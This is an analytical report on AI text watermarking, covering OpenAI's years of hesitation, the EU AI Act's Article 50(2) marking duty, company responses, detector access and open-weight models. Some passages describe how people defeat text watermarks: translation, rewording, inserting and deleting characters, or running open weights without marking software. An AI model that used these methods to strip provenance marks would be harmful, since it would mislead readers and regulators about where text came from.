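Most of the reasons above come from companies' own announcements, and companies write about safeguards they are proud of. A manager who decided against hardware protection in 2024 had no reason to publish that decision. Apple's image matching and Google's Privacy Sandbox are well documented only because the companies announced them before changing their minds. Press reports revealed OpenAI's long hesitation over its text watermark.

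Nobody has published a count of the companies that considered hardware protection, so any pattern among those that adopted it is uncertain. Suppose eight of the ten companies that shipped it had made an earlier privacy promise. That would be evidence that promises matter only if they were less common among all the companies that considered the safeguard. If 80 of 100 such companies had made one, then companies with and without a promise adopted the safeguard at the same 10% rate, and the promise made no difference.

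Companies also disclose little about what safeguards cost. Anthropic published the computing overhead of its classifiers, but Apple's and Meta's descriptions of their private clouds focus on how the protection works. An outsider can estimate the running cost from independent tests of the chips, but has no good way to estimate spending on engineers' salaries and audits, or to tell which features a team gave up.

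## Text watermarking before and after the European rule

OpenAI decided against shipping its text watermark, then shipped it after a European law took effect. Outsiders rarely see a company reverse itself on a safeguard this way. OpenAI's rivals had made different choices before they came under the same law, so comparing the companies provides a rough natural experiment on the effects of regulation.

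### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark for OpenAI's models soon after he joined the company in 2022. The technology had been ready for nearly a year when the Wall Street Journal revealed the project in August 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. OpenAI confirmed the story in an update to a blog post and gave two main reasons for withholding the watermark.

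One problem was that people could easily get around the watermark by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between the words and then deleting those characters. The last method works because the detector relies on the tokens before each word, and deleting the characters changes them.

OpenAI also worried that a detector might stigmatize honest writers, such as someone who writes English as a second language and uses ChatGPT to polish a letter. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* describes the company as hesitant to offer a feature that might harm people with benign purposes. OpenAI said it was looking into attaching metadata to text as an alternative.

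OpenAI's post did not mention its customer survey, though its managers had known for more than a year that some users might use its product less if it watermarked text and a rival did not. The reasons OpenAI gave publicly may have been sincere but incomplete.

### What rivals did before the rule

Google began watermarking text in its Gemini app in 2024, when no law required it. Its SynthID system now covers text, photos, audio and video, according to United Nations University. Google may have had more to gain from watermarking than a company that sells only a chatbot, because it also runs a search engine.

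When the Future of Life Institute checked in July 2025, Anthropic and Meta did not mark text. Their White House commitments did not cover text, so neither company was breaking them.

For more than two years, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic followed Google's example. A usable method was available, since Google had published its own in 2024 and Anthropic eventually adopted a version of it. Running costs don't explain their inaction either, which leaves the work of building a detector and the risk of annoying some customers. Even a modest benefit to Anthropic might have outweighed these, so the company probably saw almost none, or had more urgent work.

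### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name, to mark generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", a qualification quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. The duty does not cover systems that only help with editing and leave the user's text substantially unchanged.

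The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counts four duties in Article 50, two for providers and two for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Providers must add a mark that software can read, but informing readers is mostly the deployers' responsibility. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

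The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The text refers to systems rather than models, so it is unclear whether the later deadline still applies when a company puts a new model into an old chatbot. Anthropic chose the stricter reading and promised to mark the output of every model it launched from 2 August.

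A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Under the Omnibus, the lower of the two limits applies to small mid-cap companies, a category just above small businesses, so one with a turnover of €100 million could owe at most €3 million.

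Suppose marking text would cost the €10 billion company €20 million a year in engineering and lost customers, an invented figure. Even without other penalties, marking would be cheaper than risking the maximum fine if the company put the yearly chance of that fine above 6.7%. A company that defies an order may also face daily penalties. The Omnibus lets the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI, charge companies under its supervision up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €1.4 million a day in this example.

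### The Code of Practice

Article 50(2) does not name a technique, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code that explains how to comply. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, according to its *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026). Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance. Companies that use their own method must convince the market surveillance authorities that it complies, and the Commission says these authorities will assess each case individually.

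About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, 82 of them for the section on marking. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for that section. These totals are a poor measure of how many AI companies signed, because the signatories include the National Bank of Romania and seven local branches of the advertising agency McCann, none of which sells a chatbot. Even the marking section is open to companies that only make detection tools.

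Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the marking section. The November list does not include Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, or Stability AI, whose image models many other products use. Not signing isn't a breach of the law, because these companies may comply in some other way.

### How the companies responded

Anthropic was the first to act among the companies that had not watermarked text before. It announced its plans in a help-centre article, which Barnes & Thornburg took as "a fair signal that this is compliance, not a new feature". Customers cannot turn the watermark off.

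Anthropic marks text worldwide for now, but is still looking for a durable way to limit marking by region. One likely difficulty is that a developer in Texas might use Claude to write product descriptions for shoppers in Spain, and Anthropic would see only a request from Texas.

By early December, Anthropic listed 19 models that supported the watermark, including Claude Opus 3 from 2024. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. For example, if a setting makes the model always choose the most likely next word, the secret key can't affect which word is chosen.

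OpenAI waited until 5 October, about halfway through the transition, to announce that it would mark text by default in the EU and leave marking optional in its API. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which API models offer the option or what makes text in ChatGPT and Codex eligible. According to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the company has not said whether marking will become the default worldwide.

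| Company | Marked text before August 2026 | Signed the marking section | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, in Gemini | Yes | Marks text worldwide |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Marks text worldwide, with gaps on six older models |
| OpenAI | No, despite a working watermark | Yes | Default in the EU for ChatGPT and Codex, announced in October; optional in the API |
| Meta | No sign of it in 2025 | Yes | Its researchers have published a text watermark, but its use in products is unclear |
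| Mistral | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| xAI | No sign of it in 2025 | Not listed | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | No sign of it in 2025 | Not listed | Unclear |
| Alibaba | Unclear | Not listed | Unclear |

Evidence on xAI is especially limited. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that publishes guides to AI, wrote in November that ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok had been slower than others to mark text.

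The transition ended on 2 December, so there are only a few days of evidence about compliance since then. Outsiders would also struggle to gather better evidence, because they need each company's detector to test whether its text is marked. It is too early for the lack of reported fines to show that companies are complying. Before the AI Office can find a company in breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings, and the company may offer binding commitments instead.

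### Whether the law made the difference

Anthropic and OpenAI both named the AI Act in their announcements, but a company that introduces an unpopular feature would rather blame a law than take responsibility. OpenAI's choices about where to mark text are stronger evidence of the law's influence.

If OpenAI had come to see the watermark as good for its business, it would have had little reason to limit it to Europe. The company told customers that a regional launch would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", and companies do often test features in one region. But OpenAI chose the region where the law requires text to be marked. The caution also makes commercial sense given reactions like that of Reece (2026), a software developer who reported the plan on his blog, called it "largely misguided" and hoped OpenAI would not expand it.

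OpenAI marks text by default in its own products but lets API customers choose whether to mark theirs, a division that also closely matches the law. The duty to mark text falls on the provider of the finished system. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, but a company that builds a legal assistant on OpenAI's API is usually the provider of that assistant, so the duty for API output falls mostly on customers.

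OpenAI's objections from 2024 also still applied, since people can still reword a watermarked text and a detector can still make honest writers look suspect. OpenAI wrote in October that views about the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarks were still developing. It reduced the risk of false accusations by restricting access to the detector, which it could also have done in 2024.

Better algorithms, the most obvious rival explanation, could account for OpenAI's watermarking but not Anthropic's. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, and engineers may have been more willing to ship it than its predecessor. Anthropic, however, chose a method from 2024 and added it to a model from the same year. Even at OpenAI, someone may have funded the new algorithm because the deadline was approaching.

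Shared standards such as C2PA are a better explanation for images than for text. Each company still holds its own key for text watermarks, and OpenAI uses a different method from Google and Anthropic.

A better objection is that OpenAI might eventually have marked text without being forced to, because it had signed its images since 2024 and added SynthID watermarks to them on 19 May 2026, ten weeks before the duty applied. However, the AI Act had been law since 2024 and experts started drafting the code in late 2025, so OpenAI could anticipate the deadline by May. It added watermarks to audio on 31 July, two days before the duty began. Its early start on images also shows that its long refusal to mark text did not come from a general dislike of marking its output.

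The law could have worked by threatening fines or by reassuring each company that its rivals would have to mark text too. OpenAI's behaviour outside Europe suggests that reassurance was not enough. Google and Anthropic now mark text worldwide, but OpenAI still leaves ChatGPT's text unmarked by default in the United States. OpenAI once surveyed users about a hypothetical rival that didn't mark its text, and ChatGPT is now in that position there. OpenAI may still worry about losing users to xAI or to open models, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

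The law very likely caused OpenAI to mark text in Europe in 2026, and it likely caused Anthropic to act when it did, but it can't explain Google's decision. With so few companies, nobody can say whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have marked text by 2028 without the law. Large vendors were able to add the safeguard within months once they had to, so it is unlikely that engineering difficulty had been holding them back.

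### California and China

California and China have their own marking rules. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the European duty and covers AI providers with more than a million monthly users. China's labelling measures have applied since September 2025.

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required in images, video and audio | Required in file metadata |
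| Visible label | Required from deployers for deepfakes and some published text | Providers must offer users the option | Required for many kinds of content |
| Free public detector | Not available for Claude's or ChatGPT's text | Required | Not required |

California's rule provides a second test of whether OpenAI's safeguards match what the law requires. The rule requires a free public detector for images and audio but does not require marks in text. OpenAI opened its image checker to the public in May and extended it to audio on 31 July. It keeps its text detector private and does not mark ChatGPT's text in California by default. These choices all fit the requirements of the two laws, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for each.

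China relies more on labels that people can see. A chatbot's provider may have to put a notice at the start or end of a text, and social media platforms must check uploaded files for hidden labels and warn viewers. Readers don't need a detector to see the notice, but anyone who copies the text can leave it out. Providers may supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

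A statistical watermark is harder to lose than a notice because it is part of the wording, but people need a detector to find it. China's approach works for careless users who pass AI text along unchanged. Europe's could also identify AI text when someone deletes an obvious label but doesn't rewrite the text.

### Who can check a mark

The Commission says Article 50 is meant to reduce deception and manipulation, but a mark can't do much for readers who can't detect it. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark.

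Anyone can use a public checker for images, but access to text detectors is more restricted. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, plus some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations one at a time. A newsroom might get access to both detectors, but parents and other ordinary readers would not.

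Aaronson was disappointed over public detectors, but he told EUobserver that he was "gratified" to see the law pass. Byrne reported his comment on the day the transition ended.

The companies have a reasonable case for caution. A public detector with a 1% false-positive rate that checked 10 million human-written texts a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them, and some of those flags would be used in school disciplinary hearings.

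Restricted detectors can still serve part of the law's purpose, because professionals can combine evidence in ways that ordinary readers can't. For example, a propaganda campaign might publish 50 unedited posts of 60 tokens each, with a green-list watermark that makes 65% of the tokens green instead of the usual 50%. A single post would have a z-score of only 2.3, which is too low to be convincing. Tested together, the 50 posts would have a z-score of 16.4, which chance could not plausibly produce. To run this test, an investigator would first have to suspect that the posts had a common source, and the vendor would have to allow it.

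Schools are in a worse position because they need a verdict on a single essay and the student knows someone may check it. The European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, according to its question-and-answer page, and could use a review to widen access.

### Open models

People who want to avoid a watermark can also run a model themselves. The software that picks each word usually adds the watermark, which is not part of the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, can therefore run it with software that adds no watermark. A developer could try to train the watermark into the parameters, but users might erase it by training the model further.

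Such models no longer need a data centre. Willison, for example, has written about running Qwen 3.8, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop.

European law requires some products built on open models to mark their text, because a free licence does not exempt a system from Article 50. Rijsbosch and colleagues analysed how this duty applies when one company builds a product on another's model. A business that offers Europeans an essay-writing website based on Qwen is the provider of that website and must mark its text. Alibaba has no such duty merely for publishing Qwen's parameters, and neither does a student who downloads them to write one essay at home.

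OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open-source software, which would make it easier for small providers to comply with the European rule but would not stop fraudsters, who can leave the software out.
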